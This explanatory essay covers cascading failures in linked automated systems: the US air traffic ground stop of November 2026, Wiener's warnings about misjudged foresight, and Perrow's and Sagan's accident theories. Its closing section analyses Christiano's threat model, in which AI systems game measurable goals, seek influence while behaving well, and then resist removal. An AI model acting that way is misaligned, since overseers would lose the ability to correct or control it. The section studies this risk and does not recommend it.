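# Cascading failures in linked automated systems and the rising cost of misjudged foresight

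## What a cascading failure is, shown by the US flight stoppage of November 2026

A cascading failure is a failure in one part of a system that causes failures in other parts, which cause more in turn. The standard example is an electricity grid, where the current from a failed line shifts to neighbouring lines and may overload them too. The same thing can happen wherever one machine depends on another to work, as in telephone networks, payment systems, data centres and stock exchanges.

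When machines act on one another's output with no person in between, the people who design, install and connect them have to make most of the judgements about what could go wrong beforehand. An error of foresight is a harmful consequence that those people did not foresee when they started the system. The mathematician Norbert Wiener claimed in 1964 that the penalties for such errors would grow enormously as automation came into full use. The question is whether these errors do more harm as people automate more work and link the machines that do it.

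On 13 November 2026, the installation of one router in Arkansas led to a halt in airline departures across the United States. Investigators are still working on the case, and the companies involved disagree about it, but the sequence of events is fairly clear.

### The ground stop of 13 November

An airliner crossing the United States passes from one set of controllers to another. Airport towers direct take-off, approach control facilities guide the aircraft away from the airport, and 22 regional "en route" centres take over at higher altitudes. The order reverses on the way down. Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles*, quote an aviation expert who ranks the network that supports the regional centres among the country's largest telecommunications systems.

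Controllers need that network to see aircraft on radar and talk to pilots. This is a dependency, meaning that one system needs another to work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, also depends on the contractor L3Harris, which operates the network. After the stoppage, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said he wanted to move to another company but could not cancel a network that L3Harris owned, according to WXXI News' *FAA* (2026).

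L3Harris has been replacing the network's old copper lines with optical fibre. The work includes installing new routers, which direct traffic between parts of a network. These routers, made by Juniper, a subsidiary of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), let the older equipment communicate with the newer. On 21 October technicians tried and failed to install one at a radio communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas.

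The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that when a technician came back on 13 November, the router would not configure itself properly because of a fault in the primary fibre line. The technician did not know about the fault and forced the installation through. A flood of signals then went out over a backup copper line and spread across the network. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* gives Bedford's testimony at length.

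The system received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to FAA figures reported by the trade publication MeriTalk. This load destabilised the older routers that regulate the flow of radar and radio signals. Controllers began to lose signals intermittently, sometimes on their backup lines as well as their primary ones. The problem affected 17 of the 22 en route centres and several approach control facilities.

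ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) places the first instability at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time and the FAA's order to hold all departures at 3:54. The network steadied after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where new equipment had been installed about three weeks earlier. The FAA also switched off a broadcasting function on the routers where the flood began and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., four hours and 21 minutes after the order. Reports of "nearly five hours" are probably measured from the first signs of trouble.

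Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout the failure, and pilots and controllers used them to land the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Military, law enforcement and emergency flights continued.

The stoppage disrupted schedules instead. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines, and cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause them all. The tracking firm FlightAware counted 9,132, so the total depends heavily on which operators are included. Aircraft and crews ended the day in the wrong places, and cancellations continued over the weekend. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* gives a three-day total of more than 18,000 cancellations, affecting over 1.5 million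 passengers.

### The dispute over the cause

Konkel (2026), in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*, reported that officials saw no indication of a cyberattack or of a link with the Microsoft outage earlier that week. The router remains in dispute.

Bedford told the House subcommittee that there had been a "bad installation", which ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes as the preliminary root cause. The next day, Duffy told a Senate subcommittee that the event was the vendor's error and that the router itself was sound, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. He also conceded that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better.

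L3Harris gave a different account in a statement of 30 November. It blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse, and said it had asked the router manufacturer to modify the software. HPE maintains that its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". "They did not fail," a spokesperson said of the routers, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

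HPE also said on 1 December that it had received no request to update its software (Los Angeles Times, *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground*, 2026). This may not contradict L3Harris, although it seems to. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, points out that L3Harris did not name the manufacturer or the two types of router. Cisco made the older routers and has not commented.

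The three accounts are less opposed than the parties suggest. A router can correctly follow settings that are themselves wrong, and so send out traffic that an older model from another maker cannot handle. The parties mostly disagree about who should have foreseen the failure, and each has something at stake. L3Harris has a contract to keep, HPE has a product to defend, and Duffy was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise the system.

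Bedford's other admission, that the incident had exposed a flaw in the network's design, is better supported. It holds whichever explanation of the router turns out to be right, because traffic from one or two remote sites should not be able to disturb 17 control centres. The network's recovery after L3Harris blocked those sites also supports this conclusion.

Duffy and L3Harris disagree about access to the records that might settle the remaining questions. Duffy told senators that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs for the day, but the company says FAA officials began reviewing them at its headquarters on 14 November. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network and to audit the FAA's oversight of the company.

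### Why one installation spread so far

According to Bedford, the FAA's telecommunications system "breaks every day" somewhere in the country, often without affecting flights. This is because the system has redundancy, meaning spare parts or systems that take over when the main one fails. Failover is the automatic transfer of work from a failed system to a spare or neighbouring one.

A backup line makes a total outage much less likely if the two lines fail independently. If each is out one day in a hundred, both will be out on only one day in ten thousand. The gain shrinks or vanishes when whatever disables the main line can also reach the backup, and on 13 November the flood disturbed primary and backup lines together. At El Dorado, the flood even went out over the backup line. If the equipment there switched to the copper line automatically, failover kept both the site and its harmful traffic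 on the network.

Duffy's testimony adds a feedback loop, in which the result of a process feeds back into it and can strengthen it. He told senators that the configuration at El Dorado had produced "a loop of data" (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*, 2026), with messages circulating until they overwhelmed the network. In a hypothetical network where every router passes copies of each message it receives to two others, and none discards messages it has already handled, one message becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. The FAA has not published the actual traffic pattern, which may have been quite different, but in any loop of this sort the load soon bears no relation to what the original device needed to send.

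The FAA had little time to work any of this out, and the order to stop flights came eighteen minutes after the first instability. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that there is little slack to stop a fault. Radar data is tightly coupled because a controller needs an aircraft's current position, and a correct position that arrives a minute late is close to useless. Aircraft in flight cannot pause while technicians look for a fault, so the ground stop held other aircraft at the gate, the one place in the system that had slack. This protected the people already in the air but led to thousands of cancellations.

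Nobody had noticed the danger earlier. Bedford called it "a dormant vulnerability", and engineers would call it a latent defect, a fault that does no harm until particular conditions arise. Here those conditions seem to have included a damaged fibre line, a router that failed to configure, and a technician who continued anyway. Officials say the same kind of Juniper device had been installed in the FAA's network at least 68 times before without trouble.

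That record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each installation had a 4 per cent chance of causing a flood, there would still be about a one in sixteen chance of completing 68 without one. This calculation also assumes that all the installations are alike, but a latent defect causes trouble only in an unusual combination of circumstances, which may not have occurred in any of the 68. L3Harris can cite similar upgrades at thousands of sites, but success at sites with sound lines is little evidence that an upgrade will be safe at a site with a bad one.

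The FAA also made an error of foresight in scheduling maintenance. Technicians have typically worked at major air traffic facilities at night, when few aircraft are flying, and at remote sites during the day. Presumably someone judged that work at a remote site could do little harm. Bedford said he was surprised that a device at such a remote site could set off such a flood, and the FAA says it will reconsider when to schedule this work.

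### Cascading and common-cause failures

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier, update or flaw, rather than because one brought down the next.

Two pumps that keep a cellar dry can both fail through a cascade or from a common cause. If one pump jams and the other burns out because it has to move all the water, the failure has cascaded. If both pumps draw power through a single fuse and the fuse blows, they stop from a common cause, and neither pump's failure causes the other's.

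The previous nationwide ground stop, in January 2023, happened because contract workers had deleted critical files in the system that sends hazard notices to pilots and airports (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). Every airport relied on that one system, so departures stopped everywhere without a fault spreading from one airport to the next.

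The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Barriers and slack help against a cascade because they stop a fault from spreading. They don't protect two pumps on one fuse, which need separate power supplies. Adding a third pump to that fuse would waste money because it would lose power along with the other two.

Real events often mix the two, and November 2026 may be one of them. The flood spread from router to router, which is a cascade. Duffy said at first that the work in El Dorado appeared to have set off the trouble in Amarillo, which would make Amarillo's trouble part of that cascade. But both sites had new Juniper equipment, and they may also have had the same unsuitable setting, so that each would have malfunctioned under the right conditions. The response covered both possibilities. Blocking the two sites cut off the spread, and switching off broadcasting on some 60 other routers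 guarded against a flaw they might all share.

Hanson reports that an FAA outage in 2009 delayed 820 flights, and that the Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris. A similar mistake in 2026 led to 12,462 cancellations, but these two events are thin evidence that such mistakes now do much more damage. One was measured in delays and the other in cancellations, and much of the loss in 2026 followed from a decision to hold aircraft on the ground, which the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes as a matter of caution. A sound comparison would also have to count the daily breakdowns that redundancy absorbed without passengers noticing.

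## Wiener's argument that automation raises the cost of misjudged foresight

Norbert Wiener based his prediction on how automated machines work and how people supervise them, not on a record of accidents. Wiener (1894–1964) taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. During the Second World War he worked on the mathematics of anti-aircraft fire. Afterwards he refused military work and wrote for the general public about the social effects of automation.

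In 1960 Wiener was mostly concerned with machines that act too fast for people to correct them. By 1964 he was writing more about the people who give machines their goals, and about how much those people have to get right beforehand.

### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by arguing against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it does. He used programs that play draughts (checkers) to explain why he thought this was wrong.

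The best known of these was by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. The program scores each legal move on weighted features, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. It also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of position that led to wins. Wiener reported that such a program could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play. The programmer had supplied every rule, including the rule for changing the weights, without knowing which weights would result.

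In principle, someone could work out why the program made any given move, but Wiener worried that the explanation might arrive long after the machine had finished its task. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but reacts only after the car has hit it.

Being able to stop a machine is not enough either, because the operator also needs some sign of when to stop it. Wiener compared this problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may work well but the brain does not receive information about the body's position. The patient therefore cannot stand up, despite having the strength to do so.

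His most practical example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The owner goes bankrupt because the program maximises the number of bottles made and nobody compares that number with the number sold. Speed explains little of this case, since six months is plenty of time to notice a warehouse filling up. His case resembles the patient's more than the driver's. A weekly stock count could have prevented the bankruptcy, which a slower machine would only have postponed.

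Wiener nevertheless treated speed as one of the chief dangers. He wrote that people and machines operate on different time scales and that the two "do not gear together without serious difficulties", whichever is slower. Science develops over so many decades that a single scientist sees only a small part of the process and can hardly judge whether it serves the ends he cares about. A very slow process can therefore escape correction too, if it outlasts the people who are supposed to watch it.

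### Foreseeing every step

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener compared automation with the magic of folk tales, which grants what people ask for regardless of what they meant. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory. Wiener saw the same danger in programming a machine to win a war game. The machine might win by the rules in a way that exterminated its own side, unless the programmer had included survival in the definition of victory.

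People often ask for the wrong thing without any such disaster. Wiener explained that they usually pursue a goal in stages, compare each result with what they expected, and turn back if something looks wrong. A cook who tastes the soup as it simmers doesn't need to know in advance how much salt it needs. Wiener called this "tentative foresight", meaning foresight that goes up to a certain point and continues from there as new difficulties arise.

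A designer loses that freedom when the feedback runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener wrote that "we must foresee all steps of the process" and warned that the "penalties for errors of foresight", already great, "will be enormously increased as automatization comes into its full use." He was answering "gadget-minded people" who expected automation to spare them difficult thinking, and he thought they would have to do more of it, and earlier.

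"All steps" is too strong, even on Wiener's own account, because a designer needs more foresight the longer a machine runs without human checks. If the machine pauses at each stage for someone's approval, its designer can be tentative. A machine that runs for an hour between inspections requires less foresight than one that runs for a year.

Wiener also doubted that fail-safe devices would remove the problem. These devices make a breakdown take a harmless form, as when a pump fails by emptying itself of water instead of bursting under pressure. He considered them legitimate and useful against a particular danger that engineers understand, but of very little value against one that nobody has recognised. To make a pump fail safely, an engineer has to know which way of failing is safe. Backup equipment has a similar limitation. The copper line at El Dorado guarded against a broken fibre, a familiar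 danger, but not against the flood.

Wiener's last reason is that weak tools used to protect people from the full effect of their own folly, because someone with a confused or badly stated aim could do only limited harm. Better engineering removes this protection, even where the machine is slow and people watch it closely.

### Three claims and a formula

Wiener's argument contains three claims, and each could be true without the others. The foresight claim is that designers must foresee more, because a machine will carry on where a person would stop and reconsider. The monkey's paw supports this claim. The delay claim, supported by the comparison with ataxia, is that errors run for longer before anyone corrects them. The reach claim is that errors reach further and do more harm while they last, and the remark about human impotence supports it.

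Wiener gave no equation for the cost of an error. The following one is not his, but it helps to keep the claims apart:

loss = harm per day × (days to notice + days to stop) + what cannot be undone

The delay claim is about the two periods in brackets, and the reach claim is about the daily harm and the final term. The foresight claim does not appear because it is about how many errors people make, and each error brings its own loss.

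Suppose the bottle factory makes 10,000 surplus bottles a day at 10 cents each, wasting $1,000 a day. Suppose also that the owner can stop production at once and that the surplus does no lasting damage. He loses $7,000 if he notices the problem after a week and $180,000, almost 26 times as much, if he notices after 180 days, even though the machine wastes the same amount each day.

If he runs ten such factories on the same program, the second figure becomes $1.8 million. Delay and reach multiply each other. An error that does three times the daily harm for three times as long costs nine times as much, so moderate increases in both can produce the kind of enormous increase Wiener predicted.

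The final term can outweigh all the others. Once the owner is bankrupt, switching off the machine will not bring back his company. In Wiener's example of a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons, nearly all the loss is irreversible in this way, so noticing the mistake an hour later is almost useless. Faster detection therefore helps much more with surplus bottles than with a nuclear launch.

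Automation can also reduce the loss. A program that compared output with sales every evening would reveal the surplus on the first day, when it had cost $1,000. So the delay claim is true of automation that lacks feedback about the results people care about, but may be false when that feedback is present. Advocates of trial and error rely on this possibility.

### Samuel's objection

Samuel published a refutation of Wiener's article in *Science* later in 1960. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) argued that artificial intelligence was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and described it as a way of dealing with problems that people should delegate to machines. His view had not softened by March 1981. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation in his later years and called his fears "largely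 unjustified".

Samuel preferred Wiener's 1952 view that computers pose no danger from a will or purpose of their own, and that the dangers they do pose are "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this still valid in 1981, although computers had become far more complex. His objection is most persuasive if taken a little further than he took it in those comments. A computer does what its program and data make it do, so when the result is bad, somebody gave it a bad instruction, which people can find and change.

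Samuel's point about machine will does not weaken Wiener's claim about foresight. If every harmful result comes from human shortcomings, then the foresight of the people giving the instructions matters even more. Wiener agreed that the fault lay with people. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that if people let machines become smarter than themselves, the result would be suicide, not assassination.

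Writing an instruction also doesn't guarantee that the writer knows where it will lead. Wiener used Samuel's own program as evidence against the view that a programmer has foreseen whatever a program does. If Samuel had foreseen all the program's habits, he should have beaten it easily, but for a while it beat him fairly consistently.

A more serious objection to the delay claim is that people can find and change a bad instruction, and the draughts program is evidence for Samuel's side. Wiener recorded that Samuel was no expert at the game and that he started to win again after a little more instruction and practice. But mistakes are easy to learn from in draughts. Unlike a mistake by the owner of the bottle factory, a lost game does no harm, ends quickly, and has a clear winner.

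Samuel's verdict that events had proved Wiener's fears unjustified bears on both the reach claim and the prediction as a whole. Samuel was right that computers had done a great deal of good by 1981, but they could do so even while each serious mistake was becoming more damaging. Wiener was also predicting what would happen once automation was in full use. Samuel himself wrote that the automatic factory, as Wiener had imagined it, was "still not fully realized", so 1981 was too early to judge.

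### Wiener's remedies

Wiener wanted people to divide work sensibly between themselves and machines, not to give up automation. Most of his proposals would restore some chance of correcting an error before it had taken full effect.

Wiener's simplest safeguard is a handle that lets a person take control. He wrote that he would very much hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless he could take over when it was heading for a tree. The handle works here because the passenger can see the tree. By Wiener's own comparison with ataxia, a handle is only as useful as the information that reaches the person holding it, and that person also needs time to act.

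Wiener suspected that people hand decisions to machines partly to avoid personal responsibility for a disaster. Although he did not make the connection, someone with that motive also has a reason not to take over from the machine, because whoever takes over will be blamed for what happens next.

He also proposed passing the feedback through people while the work is still going on. In machine translation, for example, the machine would offer several grammatical versions of each sentence and an expert translator would choose among them. The expert's corrections would also train the machine. Wiener wanted this criticism to begin early because even a small translation error could have disproportionately large consequences if someone based an important policy on it. He took the same view of medicine, where a machine might pick out signs for a doctor to consider but should not complete the diagnosis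 alone.

This arrangement shortens the time needed to notice an error, but the work can go no faster than the expert can check it. Wiener accepted that limit and hoped only that a translator would get through considerably more text with a machine than without one. The arrangement will appeal less to an owner who automated to spend less on experts.

Wiener also argued that people must continually re-evaluate the goals themselves, because an arrangement that suits one period may be wrong for another. He was thinking mainly of whole societies, and criticised both Marxists and defenders of free enterprise for trying to make the ideas of a time long past permanent. He thought people should reassess what science contributes to a stable community "every generation or so". The same reasoning applies to a factory, though its goals need review much more often. A production target may be correct when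 the owner sets it and ruinous after demand falls, and checking that the machine is meeting the target will not reveal the problem.

In the interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener suggested using machines to improve foresight. He said people needed systems to show them what would happen if someone pushed the nuclear button in many different circumstances, and when not to push it, rather than systems to tell them when to push it.

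He had pointed out this difficulty in his book. War games always lag behind real war, and nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. A simulation built on wrong assumptions will repeat the mistakes of the people who made those assumptions. Simulation is more promising where engineers know how each part behaves but have never seen the parts in a particular combination. Many latent defects involve such combinations.

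### The missing premise about links

Wiener's examples mostly involve one machine, or one kind of machine, and the people who set its purpose. The bottle factory ruins its owner, but Wiener does not discuss whether the loss spreads to the owner's bank or glass supplier. None of the three claims implies that a fault in one machine will disable another. Even the reach claim could be true of a single powerful machine with no connections. Extending Wiener's argument to cascading failures requires a further premise about links between machines.

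Wiener came close to a premise about linked automated systems in 1960. He expected disastrous results wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other are coupled" to achieve a common purpose and do not communicate fully about what that purpose is, but he meant a person and a machine. He also knew about self-strengthening (positive) feedback. Steve Heims, in his introduction to a 1989 reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), says that Wiener tended to regard it as purely disruptive and destructive. However, a single machine can have positive feedback, so this does not supply the premise either.

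In an article for *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2015), the journalist Doug Hill paired Wiener with the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. She wrote in *The Human Condition* (1958) that human action takes place in a medium where "every reaction becomes a chain reaction". Her reason was that people respond to an action with new actions of their own, which affect others, so nobody can reliably confine the consequences to the two parties who began.

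Hill says Wiener recognised that the same is true between people and machines, and between one machine and another. He cites no passage from Wiener for this, so the premise is better credited to Hill. Later in the IEEE Technology and Society Magazine article, he gives the example of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American stock averages fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes. He describes it as a chain reaction that people later blamed on computerised trading programs.

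Arendt's reasoning doesn't transfer to machines as easily as Hill suggests. It depends on the human capacity to start something new, and a router that forwards a faulty message isn't starting anything. Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc* provides a better foundation by defining a machine as a device that converts incoming messages into outgoing ones. If one machine's output is another's input, an error in the first can pass to the second and then to a third without any of them starting anything new.

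The definition doesn't specify what happens to the error as it passes between machines. The second machine might enlarge it, pass it on unchanged or reject it, and the final cost depends heavily on which of these happens. Suppose a fault costs $1,000 on the first day and spreads so that the harm doubles each day. After a week the total is $127,000, whereas the bottle factory had lost $7,000. If the daily harm halves instead, the total will never reach $2,000, however long the fault goes unnoticed. The formula assumes a constant harm per day, so it describes cascades poorly. "Every reaction becomes a chain reaction" is also too sweeping as a description of machines, since it leaves out the errors that die away.

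Links between machines also make Wiener's remedies harder to apply. Someone with control over the first machine cannot recall the errors it has already sent to others, and each owner can re-evaluate his own system without anyone examining the combination. In Wiener's patient with ataxia, the muscles and the missing information belong to one body, but in the ground stop of November 2026, the controllers who saw the trouble worked for the FAA and the people who blocked its source worked for L3Harris.

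## Later arguments that failures become unavoidable or unrecoverable

Wiener asked designers to foresee more, which assumes that they can. The American sociologist Charles Perrow denied this for some kinds of machinery, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small faults will sooner or later combine in ways nobody could have predicted, however careful people are. Among later writers on AI, Paul Christiano argued that society may become unable to recover from a mass failure of its machines, and Andrew Critch argued that linked automated companies may do harm none of their owners chose.

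### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when over half of a reactor core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article about the theory, he counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

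Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The designers had not considered that pockets of steam might distort what the operators saw. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as their training required, which made the accident worse. Someone who arrived about two hours later realised what was wrong. Perrow thinks the whole core could have melted otherwise.

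He calls this a system accident, in which several failures interact unexpectedly and defeat the safeguards. Much more often, a single part fails in a way that people understand and could have prevented, which he calls a component failure accident. He calls system accidents "normal" because they are built into certain systems, although they may be very rare.

The systems at risk have two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. It tends to arise where parts sit close together, share a component, or form feedback loops, and where operators have only indirect information. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense. An assembly line is "linear" because a fault in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with a fault at the end.

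The other property is tight coupling, which leaves people without the time and slack to sort out the baffling combinations of faults that complexity allows. Perrow placed dozens of systems on a chart with these two properties as its axes.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

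When a dam gives way, engineers can understand the failure even if they can't stop it. A university has many unexpected interactions, but someone can usually find another lecturer or reverse a bad decision. Only systems with both unexpected interactions and little room to recover are prone to system accidents.

A simple calculation, not taken from Perrow, shows why testing cannot remove the danger. One hundred parts form 3,921,225 different sets of four. Nearly all may be harmless, but nobody can test every one. If the parts are in a line and each affects only the next, engineers need to study only 99 pairs. In a complex system, they can't tell in advance which sets they can safely ignore.

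Perrow therefore supplies much of the premise about links that Wiener's argument lacked, at least for links inside one system. He also argues that the foresight Wiener demanded has limits.

### Safety devices that cause accidents

A safety device is itself a part, so adding one to the system of 100 parts creates 161,700 new sets of four, some of which may be dangerous. Perrow therefore distrusts the usual response to an accident, which is to add another alarm or backup.

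Safety devices can also lead people to take more risks. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Normal Accidents*, Perrow found that better truck brakes did not reduce the number of accidents, because drivers who trusted the brakes drove faster through the mountains.

The space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, had both problems. Its booster rockets used pairs of rubber seals called O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second. Managers had also believed that the shuttle would survive a launch in cold weather because there was a backup seal.

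Leveson and colleagues, who approach safety as engineers, accept Perrow's point about backups but not his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. That conclusion would follow only if every safety measure made a system more complex, but many make it simpler. For example, a factory can replace a poisonous chemical with a harmless one or remove a connection it does not need.

Perrow's advice supports them. He complains that nuclear plants keep spent fuel in pools on top of the plant, where a power failure could set off a second disaster, although the engineering doesn't require it. If moving the pools would prevent such an accident, it is inevitable only in plants that leave them there. His claim is therefore best understood as applying to a particular design, and the practical dispute is over how much a safer design would cost.

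His 1984 book sorted technologies into three groups by weighing their potential for catastrophe against their benefits and the cost of alternatives. He wanted society to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict others, such as some marine transport and genetic engineering, and tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants and air travel. In the later article he added that owners should bear the costs of their accidents and that dangerous plants should be smaller and further from towns.

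Perrow did not expect better management to be enough, because tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of control. A tightly coupled system needs central control, since only people at the top can see the whole system and respond quickly. If the system is also complex, it needs local control as well, since only the operators on the spot can make sense of odd interactions between small faults. Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both, and he saw no clear solution except massive and inefficient redesign.

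### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal was a hard case for the theory because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident. Sagan compared the theory with the view of high-reliability researchers that well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology with very few accidents.

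Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found what his publisher, Princeton University Press, calls a hidden history of "close calls". In January 1968, for example, a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland and contaminated the area. The next day, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

Sagan noticed that the bomber had been there partly as a safety measure. Its crew were watching the early-warning radar station at Thule, so that commanders who lost contact with the station could ask them whether an attack had destroyed it. If the bomber had crashed into the station, commanders would have lost contact with both at once and might have mistaken this for a Soviet strike.

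He concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better than its rival. He added two reasons why organisations fail to learn. People can process only a limited amount of information, and groups within an organisation protect their own interests. As Perrow summarises the findings, training was ineffective, and units often learned nothing from accidents or drew lessons that made matters worse.

However, near misses are ambiguous evidence. Leveson and colleagues point out that the same cases could show either good luck or effective defences. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* also notes that at least some safety systems did prevent a detonation. Sagan's archives are therefore stronger evidence that organisations don't reliably learn from their mistakes than that a nuclear accident is bound to happen.

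Sagan has kept to the more pessimistic view. In a later review, *On the Brink*, he wrote that accidents will happen and that American nuclear policy too often appears to be based on the assumption that they won't. He also argued that no reasonable policy requires more than a thousand weapons ready for immediate launch. Taking weapons off immediate-launch alert loosens the coupling because it gives people time to discover that a warning is false.

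### Whether anyone could prove Perrow wrong

Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow defines complexity and coupling vaguely and applies them to whole industries, although designs within an industry differ. They also say that his chart does not match the accident record. It places aircraft in the dangerous corner, yet airlines have very few accidents, and it places mining lower, although mining has always been dangerous.

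Part of this criticism is mistaken. Perrow's chart places chemical plants among the dangerous systems, separate from most manufacturing, but Leveson and colleagues also cite them as dangerous factories that he had rated as safe. Deaths in mines don't count against him either, because he expected linear systems to have many component failures. A fair test would count only system accidents.

That test is hard to apply because someone has to decide which accidents were system accidents and which systems are complex. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how complex a system was from how often it had accidents, in which case the chart's agreement with the accident record would be partly circular. He said others should test it with stricter definitions and new cases. He later cited a petroleum industry study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured both properties and,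 in his view, supported the theory.

"Inevitable but rare" is also hard to refute. Suppose 400 plants each have a one in 10,000 chance of a system accident every year. On average there will be one accident every 25 years, and about two in three decades will pass without any. Neither a long quiet period nor a single accident would prove much. Without an estimated rate, no one can use the theory to predict how often accidents will happen or how much they will cost.

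Perrow concedes that Challenger, the Chernobyl reactor explosion, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, all famous disasters of the 1980s, were not true system accidents, because in each case people had made large and avoidable mistakes. This is his most damaging concession for Wiener's prediction about penalties. The Bhopal leak killed at least 4,000 people, while at Three Mile Island, Perrow's model case, the feared release of radiation never came.

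Bhopal also made him think about why catastrophes are so rare. The US government calculated that 17 releases from American plants in 20 years could have done as much harm. None did, because the wind, the time of day or the distance from houses happened to be favourable. The harm an error does may therefore depend as much on where people live as on how complex the machine is.

Perrow changed his mind about links between systems too. Many people expected computers to fail in large numbers on 1 January 2000, because older programs stored years as two digits. Repairs prevented most of the failures, and the rest stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, and that his theory applied better to single systems, such as a nuclear plant, than to the loose networks connecting them.

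This reassurance may be out of date. In a set of slides, the safety researcher Woods (2025) describes outages in which one breakdown removes essential services from many apparently unrelated users, citing the failure at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025. Leveson and colleagues attributed the safety of air traffic control to loose coupling, since the airspace consists of separate sectors with only limited contact between them. But in the ground stop of November 2026, most of the regional centres lost signals together because a shared network linked them. The centres were more tightly coupled on the ground than they appeared, though loose coupling in the air, in the form of spacing between aircraft, still gave controllers room to land everyone safely.

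### Christiano's failure without recovery

After the accident at Three Mile Island, people were still in charge and could clean up and change the rules. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2019) imagined a failure that leaves people unable to do either. The essay describes two ways of losing control of AI.

The first happens slowly, as machines become much better at reaching goals people can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, than goals people care about, such as a fall in crime. Wiener's bottle factory has the same fault.

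The second way is sudden. Developers train AI systems by trying out a huge number of behaviours and keeping those that score well. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence for its own sake. They would score well too, because being useful and well-behaved would lead people to give them more work. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems.

Meanwhile, people hand over more of the economy, policing and defence to automated systems. Eventually "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure", by which he means many of these systems going wrong at once, with each failure adding to the others. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then exposes a few systems to conditions unlike those they trained on, and they fail. Their failures make conditions even stranger for the other systems, so more of them fail, and frightened people make further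 mistakes.

The argument needs several premises, and more than half of them would apply to machines with no aims at all.

| Premise | Does it concern AI motives? |
|---|---|
| Society can no longer do essential work without automated systems | No |
| Those systems fail in conditions unlike those of their training or testing | No |
| Each failure makes conditions more unusual for the remaining systems | No |
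| A shock comes when society is already vulnerable | No |
| Training produces some influence-seeking systems, and people cannot identify them | Yes |
| Those systems behave well until recovery becomes impossible, and then stop | Yes |
| People cannot remove them afterwards | Yes |

The first four premises are enough for a disaster. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* explains that even correlated failures don't require a motive. Identical AI agents can all make the same mistake with the same confidence, and a supervisor may take this for agreement among independent checkers.

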